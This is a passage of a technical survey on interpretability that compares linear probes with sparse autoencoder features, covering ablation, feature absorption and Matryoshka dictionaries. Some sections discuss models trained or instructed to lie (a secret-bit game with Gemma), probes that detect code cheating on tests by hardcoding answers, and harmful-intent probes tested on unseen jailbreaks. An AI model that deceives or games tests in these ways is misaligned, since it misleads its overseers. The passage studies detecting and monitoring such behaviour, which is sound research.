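|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 5% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A large gradient alone evidently does not explain the shared features' effect. One reason is that neither ranking accounts for how strongly a feature is active. If $f_i$ is zero on these statements, there is nothing to subtract, however large the gradient or the alignment.

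For the top row, Tiwari and colleagues corrected for this by training a mask to find the features that contribute most to the probe's score, which depends on strength as well as alignment. Only 3 of those 16 features are among the 16 closest to the probe's direction, and removing the mask's 16 flips nearly three times as many answers as removing the closest 16. The features that the probe relies on for these statements therefore affect the model's behaviour. The assumption that failed is that one can identify them from the probe's weights and the decoder alone, and Tiwari and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way.

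The probe's direction clearly matters, since removing it flipped 18.1% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues' inference that the shared features carry about two thirds of this effect is doubtful, because removing those features took away only about 5% of the probe's score, whereas removing the direction takes away all of it. Most of what the shared features contribute must lie along other directions, and losing that contribution probably caused most of the flips seen when the features were removed.

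The flips may also have little to do with truth, since a general push towards "False" could produce the same pattern. In a test on 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710 of them, despite the instruction. Removing the shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" and only 4 answers from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

These results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, to 12.2% versus 8.5%. They had also set aside an ordinary logistic-regression probe, because changing its penalty replaced most of its top 30 features while its training accuracy stayed at 98% or more. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat on tests, the dictionary missed 74% of the signal.

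### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

The distinction between decodability and use is older than sparse autoencoders. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from their context, uses the properties that a probe can decode from it. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove each of six grammatical and semantic properties of words from the final layer's 768-entry activations. For each property, they kept removing directions until a linear probe could predict it little better than by always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

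| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
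| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could decode the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information from the model did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The results in the table need to be compared with the random control. Removing grammatical relations severely hurt prediction, but it meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much harm.

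Elazar and colleagues also removed coarse part of speech from earlier layers and trained new probes on later ones. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points, so removing a property from one layer does not keep it out of later layers. The activations presumably still identified the word itself, which would let later layers recompute its likely part of speech, such as verb for "walk".

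### Measuring what a removal leaves behind

Elazar and colleagues wanted a removal to be *complete*, leaving nothing of the target property, and *selective*, leaving everything else alone. (This is not the same quantity as Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned both requirements into scores. They trained separate *validation probes* on data that the intervention had not used. After a complete removal, a validation probe should give each of the property's $k$ values equal probability, so they defined completeness as

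$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probe's prediction, $U$ is the uniform distribution and $\delta$ is the total variation distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences). For a noun that is either singular or plural, $k$ is 2. If the validation probe still gives "plural" a probability of 95%, then $\delta$ is 0.45 and completeness is only 0.1. Selectivity is high when the probe's predictions about other properties barely change.

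Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___". In the final layer, iterative nullspace projection had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation towards the opposite value, for example from singular to plural. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity was 0.72.

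Two thirds of the information seems to survive an ordinary removal, possibly only because the validation probe is unreliable here. English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, so an activation without grammatical number is unlike anything the probe was trained on. Canby and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend swapping values rather than erasing them. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied similar scores to the larger model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported perfect completeness for a new method.

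A removal can also fail because it is imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes three comparisons. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than iterative nullspace projection. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, such a result provides no evidence that the model uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE remove the property more precisely, and removing random directions never did more damage than either method.

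The most direct way to check whether an ablation is complete is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) did this after removing a single probe direction, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, with random subspaces of the same size as a control, and found that several representations that had seemed irrelevant supported most of the model's performance. In every pretrained model Jiang studied, the layer where a variable was easiest to read differed from the layer where deleting it did the most damage.

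### A bracket-matching network

A small network that matches brackets shows how hard it is to interpret an ablation that has no effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The *depth* is the number of open brackets at each point in the string, so in "([{}])" it goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

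A linear probe on the network's final activations could estimate depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values. Another probe estimated how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure, with a correlation of 0.35. Ablating the depth direction had almost no effect on whether the network closed distant brackets correctly. Removing eight directions for nesting distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 48.5 for eight random directions. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket, accuracy fell by 97 points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked attention to a random position.

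Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network relies on finding the right bracket rather than on the depth and distance directions in the residual stream. The attention result is convincing, but the ablations are weaker evidence. The probes read the output of the second layer, which is the last, and the ablations apparently took place there too. By that point the network has already found the matching bracket, so removing depth cannot show whether the search used depth.

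Another of their experiments suggests that the search uses at least some of this information. The model computes attention by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Removing the probe-aligned directions from both reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, from a starting value of about 0.98. Sharma and colleagues accept that attention probably uses these directions. However, they don't report the effect of removing random directions in this test, and the removed subspaces had 8 to 32 dimensions in a network whose activations have only 64.

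The ablation method also failed on a variable that the network certainly needs, the type of the most recent open bracket. A linear probe could identify this type with perfect accuracy, but removing the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the variable in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream, but it is more likely that the ablation left the type in place. The output layer receives only the final activation, which must contain the type for the network to choose the right closing bracket.

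### Why an ablation might change nothing

Suppose a probe reads a property accurately, but ablating the probe's direction does not change the model's behaviour. At least four explanations are possible, and different experiments distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The removal was incomplete | A new probe on the ablated activations still recovers the property, and removing further directions harms performance |
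| The model has another copy or can rebuild the property | New probes fail where the ablation took place but succeed in later layers, and removing the property there too harms performance |
| The ablation came too late | The same ablation in an earlier layer harms performance |
| The model does not use the property | New probes fail at the ablated layer and in all later layers, but performance stays the same |

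The last explanation needs a positive control as well, because the procedure should harm performance when applied to a property that the model is known to use. Even then, linear probes cannot rule out a nonlinear copy. (Later components can also compensate for a loss, which complicates all these tests.)

Another copy of the information may take a different route through the network. Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers to match verbs with their subjects. In three of them, blocking a single attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth's accuracy did not fall to chance until they blocked the link in both layers. Someone who tested only the second layer of that network could have concluded that it did not need information from the subject.

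Removing more directions does not always show whether a model uses what a probe reads, because a more complete removal may be less selective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding images and generating them. A probe along one direction in the understanding pathway had 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing up to 32 directions harmed performance, but at least as much on logic tasks as on spatial ones.

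*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar null result in models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could decode the puzzles' constraints, but ablating the probes' directions had about as much effect as ablating random ones. This does not show that the models ignore the constraints, because the ablation may not have removed them.

### When truth and compliance have the same label

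We need to know what a probe reads before we can ask whether the model uses it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) introduces a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one, however accurate it is.

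In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so a probe that ranks these conversations by the true bit with an AUROC of $a$ ranks them by the prescribed answer with an AUROC of $1 - a$. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied to rivals in every test conversation. In the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

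The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the change of labels may not account for the whole improvement. The bit was in the prompt and the probe might have been reading a copy of it, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model had worked anything out. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The model in that variant had instructions to lie but no special training, and it lied to rivals only about half the time.

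Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. In a version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on ally conversations, each with a different wording of the instructions. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The probe trained on both roles read the truth better than the ally-trained probe, but steering along its direction changed the model's answers less. Jayabahu steered layer 32 of an instructed version of Gemma along each probe's direction, in rival conversations where the true bit was 1. Depending on the steering strength, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% along the ally-trained direction, but only from 37% to 52% along the direction trained on both roles. Ablation could not show whether the model used the truth, because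 it did not fully remove the bit. A new probe recovered the bit perfectly after Jayabahu removed one direction, and removing up to eight still left more of it than a shuffled-label test would produce by chance. Jayabahu therefore draws no conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour.

The same ambiguity affects Tiwari and colleagues' main experiment. Every statement came with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so the prescribed answer was always "False" for true statements and "True" for false ones. Their probe could have been reading the prescribed answer instead of the statement's truth. Training it on statements with truthful instructions as well would separate the two labels, and repeating the ablations with that probe would show whether the direction that changes the model's answers is related to truth.

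## A first-letter feature that fails to fire on some words

Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe was hard to interpret because a statement's truth always determined the answer the prompt called for. Identifying a word's first letter avoids this problem, since anyone can check the spelling without consulting the model. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders on this task, found words for which the two gave opposite answers, and used ablation to determine which was wrong.

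The model was the small Gemma-2-2B, and most of the autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on it. Each prompt contained examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with an incomplete one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at the word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then picked the dictionary entry whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe's. They use *feature* for a concept that the model itself represents and *latent* for a dictionary entry, which makes it easier to discuss whether the two match.

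The chosen latents never classified first letters as well as the probes did. In dictionaries with few active latents per token, they gave few false alarms but missed many words. With many active latents per token, they missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

### Where the S in "short" went

Latent 6510 was one of the better latents in a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000, of which 59 are active on an average token. It looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could name its first letter. If latent 6510 were the model's feature for "starts with S", its inactivity would mean that the layer did not represent the S in "short", but the probe's result implied that the layer did represent it.

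Chanin and colleagues looked for another latent that might carry the missing information and found latent 1085, which was active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), about a fifth of 6510's. Anyone ranking latents by alignment alone would probably have dismissed it. But its strength on "short" was about five times that of 6510, presumably compared with 6510's strength on words where 6510 is active. A latent's contribution along a direction is its strength multiplied by its alignment, so 1085 supplied roughly the usual amount of the S direction.

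They then set each latent to zero in turn and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. They added back the reconstruction error each time so that the autoencoder's imperfections would not affect the output. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the logit difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5.

Ablating 1085 might have had this effect even if 1085 did not carry the first letter. The ablation also removes other information about the word "short", and later layers might have used the word's identity to work out its spelling. To test this, Chanin and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from 1085's decoder direction, much as amnesic probing subtracts it from an activation, and ablated only what remained. This had no significant effect, so the small part of 1085 along the probe's direction had accounted for nearly all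 of the original effect.

The layer did represent the S, as the probe indicated, but the description of latent 6510 was inaccurate. A more accurate description is "starts with S, except in 'short'", while latent 1085 represents "short" and "starts with S" together. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

Absorption is a form of *feature splitting*, in which a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Splitting can be harmless. In one layer 0 dictionary, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, so they don't conflict with a probe for it. In absorption, by contrast, the general latent fails to fire on some words, and nobody would guess these exceptions from the passages on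 which it is most active.

### Why sparse training favours the merger

The sparsity penalty is enough to explain absorption. Let $f_S$ and $f_{\text{short}}$ be the model's features for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose they are orthogonal unit vectors. Ignoring everything else in the activation, "short" gives $h = f_S + f_{\text{short}}$, and another S word gives $h = f_S$. Suppose every decoder direction also has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

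A dictionary with one latent per feature represents "short" with two latents, each at strength 1, so the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths, is 2. A merged latent with direction $(f_S + f_{\text{short}})/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the same activation at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The general latent can then stay inactive on "short".

| Input | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with a merged latent for "short" |
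|---|---|---|
| Another S word | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so the general latent can still write the full S direction on other words. Its encoder only has to subtract the "short" direction, giving $\mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_S - f_{\text{short}})^\top h\big)$, which is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

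The merger can also happen gradually. If the specific latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the S direction, the strengths on "short" are $1-\delta$ for the general latent and $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ for the specific one. Their sum,

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, which lets the penalty fall all the way to 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give the calculation for directions of length 1 and any two strengths. They also cover TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty but allow only a fixed number of active latents. There, absorption frees one latent to represent something else.

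The calculation depends on a hierarchy in which "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If "short" occurred alone, the merged latent would wrongly add "starts with S", and the dictionary would need a third latent to avoid the error.

### Four features with known directions

Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations. They created four features as directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the activations and the other three in 5% each. The autoencoder had exactly four latents and trained on 100 million activations.

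When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, allowing feature 1 to occur only with feature 0. Feature 1's overall frequency stayed at 5%, so rarity can't explain any change in the results. One latent now wrote feature 0 but was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and another wrote the sum of features 0 and 1. The autoencoder still recovered the two independent features.

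Real features vary in strength. In a variant where feature 0's strength also varied, the dictionary absorbed feature 0 only partially. When features 0 and 1 both had a strength of 1, the general latent had a strength of 0.22 and the specific one 1.27, which matches the formula above with $\delta$ at about 0.78. A completely merged latent would have fixed the ratio between the two features, so the general latent stayed weakly active to correct that ratio. When feature 0 fell to 0.75, the general latent switched off. Absorption was also partial when the hierarchy was looser. With feature 0 absent from 5% of feature 1's occurrences, the general latent had a strength of 0.67 when both features were present.

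People who use sparse autoencoders often assume that training will recover a network's features if those features are linear and sparse. The experiment refutes this for features that form a hierarchy, even with one latent available per feature and no noise. In the terms of Lin and Liu's list, basis recoverability fails, and monosemanticity fails with it. Reconstruction error gives no warning, because the absorbed dictionary reconstructs just as well. (Losing information in reconstruction is a separate fault.)

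The independent control is only partly reassuring, because a larger dictionary might have had room for latents that stood for combinations of features, as some latents did for arrangements of Othello discs. Toy results may also depend on how many features are active at once. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) contrasts its findings with toy studies in which autoencoders do recover the true features under favourable conditions. Two possible reasons for the difference are that it had about eight features active at once and that it counted a match only at a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more.

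### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all the main latents for its first letter were inactive, and one other latent had both a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

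They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in dictionaries with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same trend in both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. Changing the size or sparsity of a dictionary is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. A smaller dictionary absorbs less, but it can also represent fewer concepts.

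The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the test misses words whose first letter is spread over several latents and words on which the main latent is weakly active. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the first-letter information to the end of the prompt, and ablating anything at the word has little effect. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this limit by replacing the ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. This version works in every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed information, and its rates are not directly comparable with the original ones.

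### Dictionaries designed to prevent it

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The training loss adds up the errors,

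$$\sum_{m} \lVert h - D(z_{1:m}) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $z_{1:m}$ contains only the first $m$ latents. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one. If the general latent is inactive on "short", the first group's reconstruction lacks the S, and the later latent cannot make up for it. Absorption now increases the error.

In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active latents. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. For many purposes, the tenfold reduction in absorption outweighs these drawbacks.

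But nesting has a less visible drawback. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, point out that the inner groups are small dictionaries with too few latents for all the features. A latent in such a dictionary can reduce the average error by mixing in parts of features that tend to occur with its own, which they call *hedging*. In a toy case, a dictionary had one latent for two features. The general feature was present 25% of the time, and the specific feature was present 5% of the time and only together with the general one. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one.

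Squared error alone predicts almost exactly this mixture. If the latent's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the general feature, the best reconstruction maximises

$$0.25\cos^2\theta + 0.10\sin\theta\cos\theta + 0.05\sin^2\theta,$$

which gives $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the specific feature never makes the latent active on additional inputs.

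Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get larger, while hedging gets worse as they get smaller. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two by giving the inner groups of a Matryoshka dictionary less weight in the loss. In Gemma-2-2B, the best compromise gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting dictionary scored better than both a standard dictionary and an ordinary Matryoshka one on several tests, and absorption stayed low. They expect some absorption and hedging to remain because no single weighting suits every feature.

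Other designs change the penalty. OrtSAE penalises latents that have similar directions. Jin and colleagues add a term, C²R, computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each pair of latents with similar directions, it sums the squares of each latent's strengths over the batch, takes the square root of each sum, and adds the two results. Suppose a batch contains 100 S words, one of which is "short". With separate latents, the total is $\sqrt{100} + 1 = 11$. With absorption, it is $\sqrt{99} + \sqrt{2} \approx 11.36$, so the separate latents have the lower penalty. The ordinary L1 penalty on the same batch is lower with absorption, at 100.41 against 101 for separate latents.

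The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 100 active latents per token. The output score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions when it replaces the activation, and 1 is perfect. Dead latents are those that never activate.

| Design | Absorption rate | Output score | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 | 0.06% |
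| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 | 4.61% |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 | 0.10% |

The absorption rates are averages over five training runs, and the uncertainty ranges for OrtSAE and C²R overlap. C²R cuts absorption by about two thirds without measurably worsening the output, while the Matryoshka design cuts it further but worsens the output slightly. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 0.147 with BatchTopK, 0.041 with C²R and 0.035 with Matryoshka. On Qwen3-8B, all four designs had rates below 0.01, so absorption varies widely between models.

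Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning specific latents to general parent latents and letting them be active only when their parents are. On GPT-2 small, this design had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka dictionary and reconstructed activations better, but it left many more latents dead. Another hierarchical design, based on an algorithm called matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction in the comparison but more absorption than an ordinary TopK autoencoder, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether latents mean what they seem to mean.

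### Concepts without an answer key

The probe could be used to settle the disagreement over "short" because the spelling gives the correct label and ablations confirmed that the model uses the probe's direction. The absorption rates for the newer designs were also measured on first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, but the test still needs a probe trained on labelled examples.

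For a concept such as deception, labels are scarce and often disputed. Suppose a latent is active on many deceptive messages but inactive on a new one. The new message may be honest, or a latent for one kind of deception may have absorbed the general feature. The passages that most activate the general latent would look equally convincing in both cases.

No method for finding absorption without labels is reliable yet. In the toy experiments, an absorbed latent's encoder and decoder had different directions. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this mismatch in real dictionaries, but warn that it may have other causes. One could also search for pairs of latents that have similar effects on later layers but are never active together. That search would also return latents for two different city names, because a single token can't be both cities.

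Finding the hierarchies is just as difficult. A common method treats one latent as the parent of another if it is almost always active when the other is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues found that this made a latent for time words, such as "today" and "morning", the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on the political words for no apparent reason. They filter out such pairs by training a probe to predict when the child latent is active and checking whether both latents align with the probe. This needs no human labels, but if the child latent fails to fire on some words it should, the probe will learn those exceptions too.

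## Harmful-intent detection, where simple probes beat dictionary features

Chanin and colleagues could check every latent against the spelling of a word. Harmful intent can't be checked this way, but a detector for it would be far more useful, because developers want to know when a user is asking a model for help with something dangerous. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two kinds of detector on the same model, an ordinary linear probe and a probe that could use only a few dictionary latents. The restricted probe coped worse with tricks it hadn't seen in training, though the researchers had expected it to cope better.

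It was reasonable to expect a probe limited to a few latents to generalize better than an ordinary probe. With a limited set of examples, a probe can learn cues that accompany harmful requests in one collection of prompts but not in others, such as a style of punctuation. An ordinary probe has several thousand weights, so it can easily pick up such cues. If each latent stands for a concept the model uses, and harmful intent is a simple combination of a few of these concepts, such as danger and violence, then a probe limited to a few latents should find those concepts and have little room for anything else. Its failure means that at least one of these two assumptions is wrong.

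### Jailbreaks the probes had not seen

Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another, then made both harder to classify. They added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model answer something it would normally refuse) to some of the harmful requests, and kept the label "harmful" even when the jailbreak worked. They also placed harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, and labelled those prompts harmless, so a detector that only looks for alarming words would misclassify them.

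| | Training | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and an optimised string of nonsense | Two other well-known jailbreaks |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words; ignore one item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals; suggest synonyms |

The unfamiliar prompts also came from different collections, one of which contained harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. All the probes used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

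The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand.

No single latent from the original Gemma Scope dictionaries could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted it and classified new prompts of the familiar kind almost perfectly, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Part of the problem was that the dictionaries had been trained on text that contained no chat replies from the model. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap. These results, along with similar ones from other groups, led the team to put less effort into dictionaries. This was an early step in the shift towards practical problems that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) sets out.

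The comparison was slightly biased against the dictionaries, because Smith and colleagues had used them to clean the data. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues checked the prompts and found that only the harmless ones included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned these differences too and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

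A near-perfect AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the thresholds of its harmful-request probes did not carry over from one dataset to another. On an independent set of prompts, those probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Smith and colleagues included harmless prompts containing harmful text in their training data, which should help, but they report no false-alarm rate.

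### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Dictionary features might be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent in particular. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simple probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most of the results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each dictionary probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

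If you train enough dictionary probes, some will beat the standard methods by luck. To avoid being misled by these lucky wins, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who has five standard methods and, for each task, picks the one that does best on validation data. They recorded that method's score on separate test data, then repeated the process with dictionary probes added to the options. The change in the test score shows how much the dictionary probes help in practice.

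With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this but thought dictionaries would help under harder conditions. They tried training sets of as few as two examples and sets in which one class made up only 5% of the data. Neither produced a meaningful average gain. Dictionary probes also did no better than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, with up to half the training labels flipped.

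Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the kind of text between training and testing for eight tasks, and logistic regression generally performed better than probes that used latents. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. As with absorption, a description based on the latent's most active passages would not reveal this failure. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant to a task improved performance by much less than changing the text had reduced it. The loss therefore came mainly from relevant latents failing on new text, rather than from probes relying on irrelevant ones.

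Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that dictionary probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. Their dictionary probes used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, whereas those of Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. In a test on 60 of the datasets, switching to the highest strength raised the dictionary probes' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token, and when they could also combine information from the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

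A single dictionary latent helped reveal wrong labels in a standard collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, though Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could also have revealed them. The latent, which was active on ungrammatical text, often disagreed with the labels, and the labels were often wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, it was much more accurate than logistic regression. Its overall accuracy against corrected labels was about the same, so it must have made more mistakes than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences.

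### One probe on three inputs

These scores show that dictionary probes lose something, but not where they lose it. The dictionary may have discarded the information, or it may have kept the information but spread it over too many latents for a small probe to use. Because the activation $h$ is the sum of the reconstruction $D(z)$ and the reconstruction error $e$, a linear probe's score also splits into two parts:

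$$w^\top h = w^\top D(z) + w^\top e.$$

Running the same probe on the raw activation, the reconstruction and the error shows how much of its signal the dictionary has kept.

Tiwari and colleagues' second probe is a clear example. It separates correct programs from ones that cheat, passing the visible tests only because the answers are written into the code. The probe comes from earlier work by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues and uses layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. Tiwari and colleagues split its margin as follows.

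| Input to the probe | Margin | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 3.84 | 100% |
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 26% |
| Reconstruction error | 2.84 | 74% |

They then selected latents with a trained mask, as they had for the truth probe, and ablated the top 50. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the raw activation. Ablating more latents never flipped more than 4.5% of the predictions on the raw activation.

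Ablating a set of latents $S$ subtracts the same amount, $\sum_{i \in S} f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$, from both scores. If that sum is 1.2 on a typical program, the score on the reconstruction falls from 1.00 to −0.20 and the prediction flips, while the score on the raw activation falls from 3.84 to 2.64 and the prediction stays the same. Most of the evidence is in a part of the activation that the dictionary does not represent, so someone who looked only at the reconstruction would wrongly conclude that these 50 latents were behind many of the probe's decisions.

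An overall measure of reconstruction quality can miss this problem. For their truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues report a respectable average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the reconstructions and the original activations. But a probe uses a single direction out of thousands, and a dictionary could lose that direction entirely with little effect on the average. The split in the table is a better check and takes only a few lines of code.

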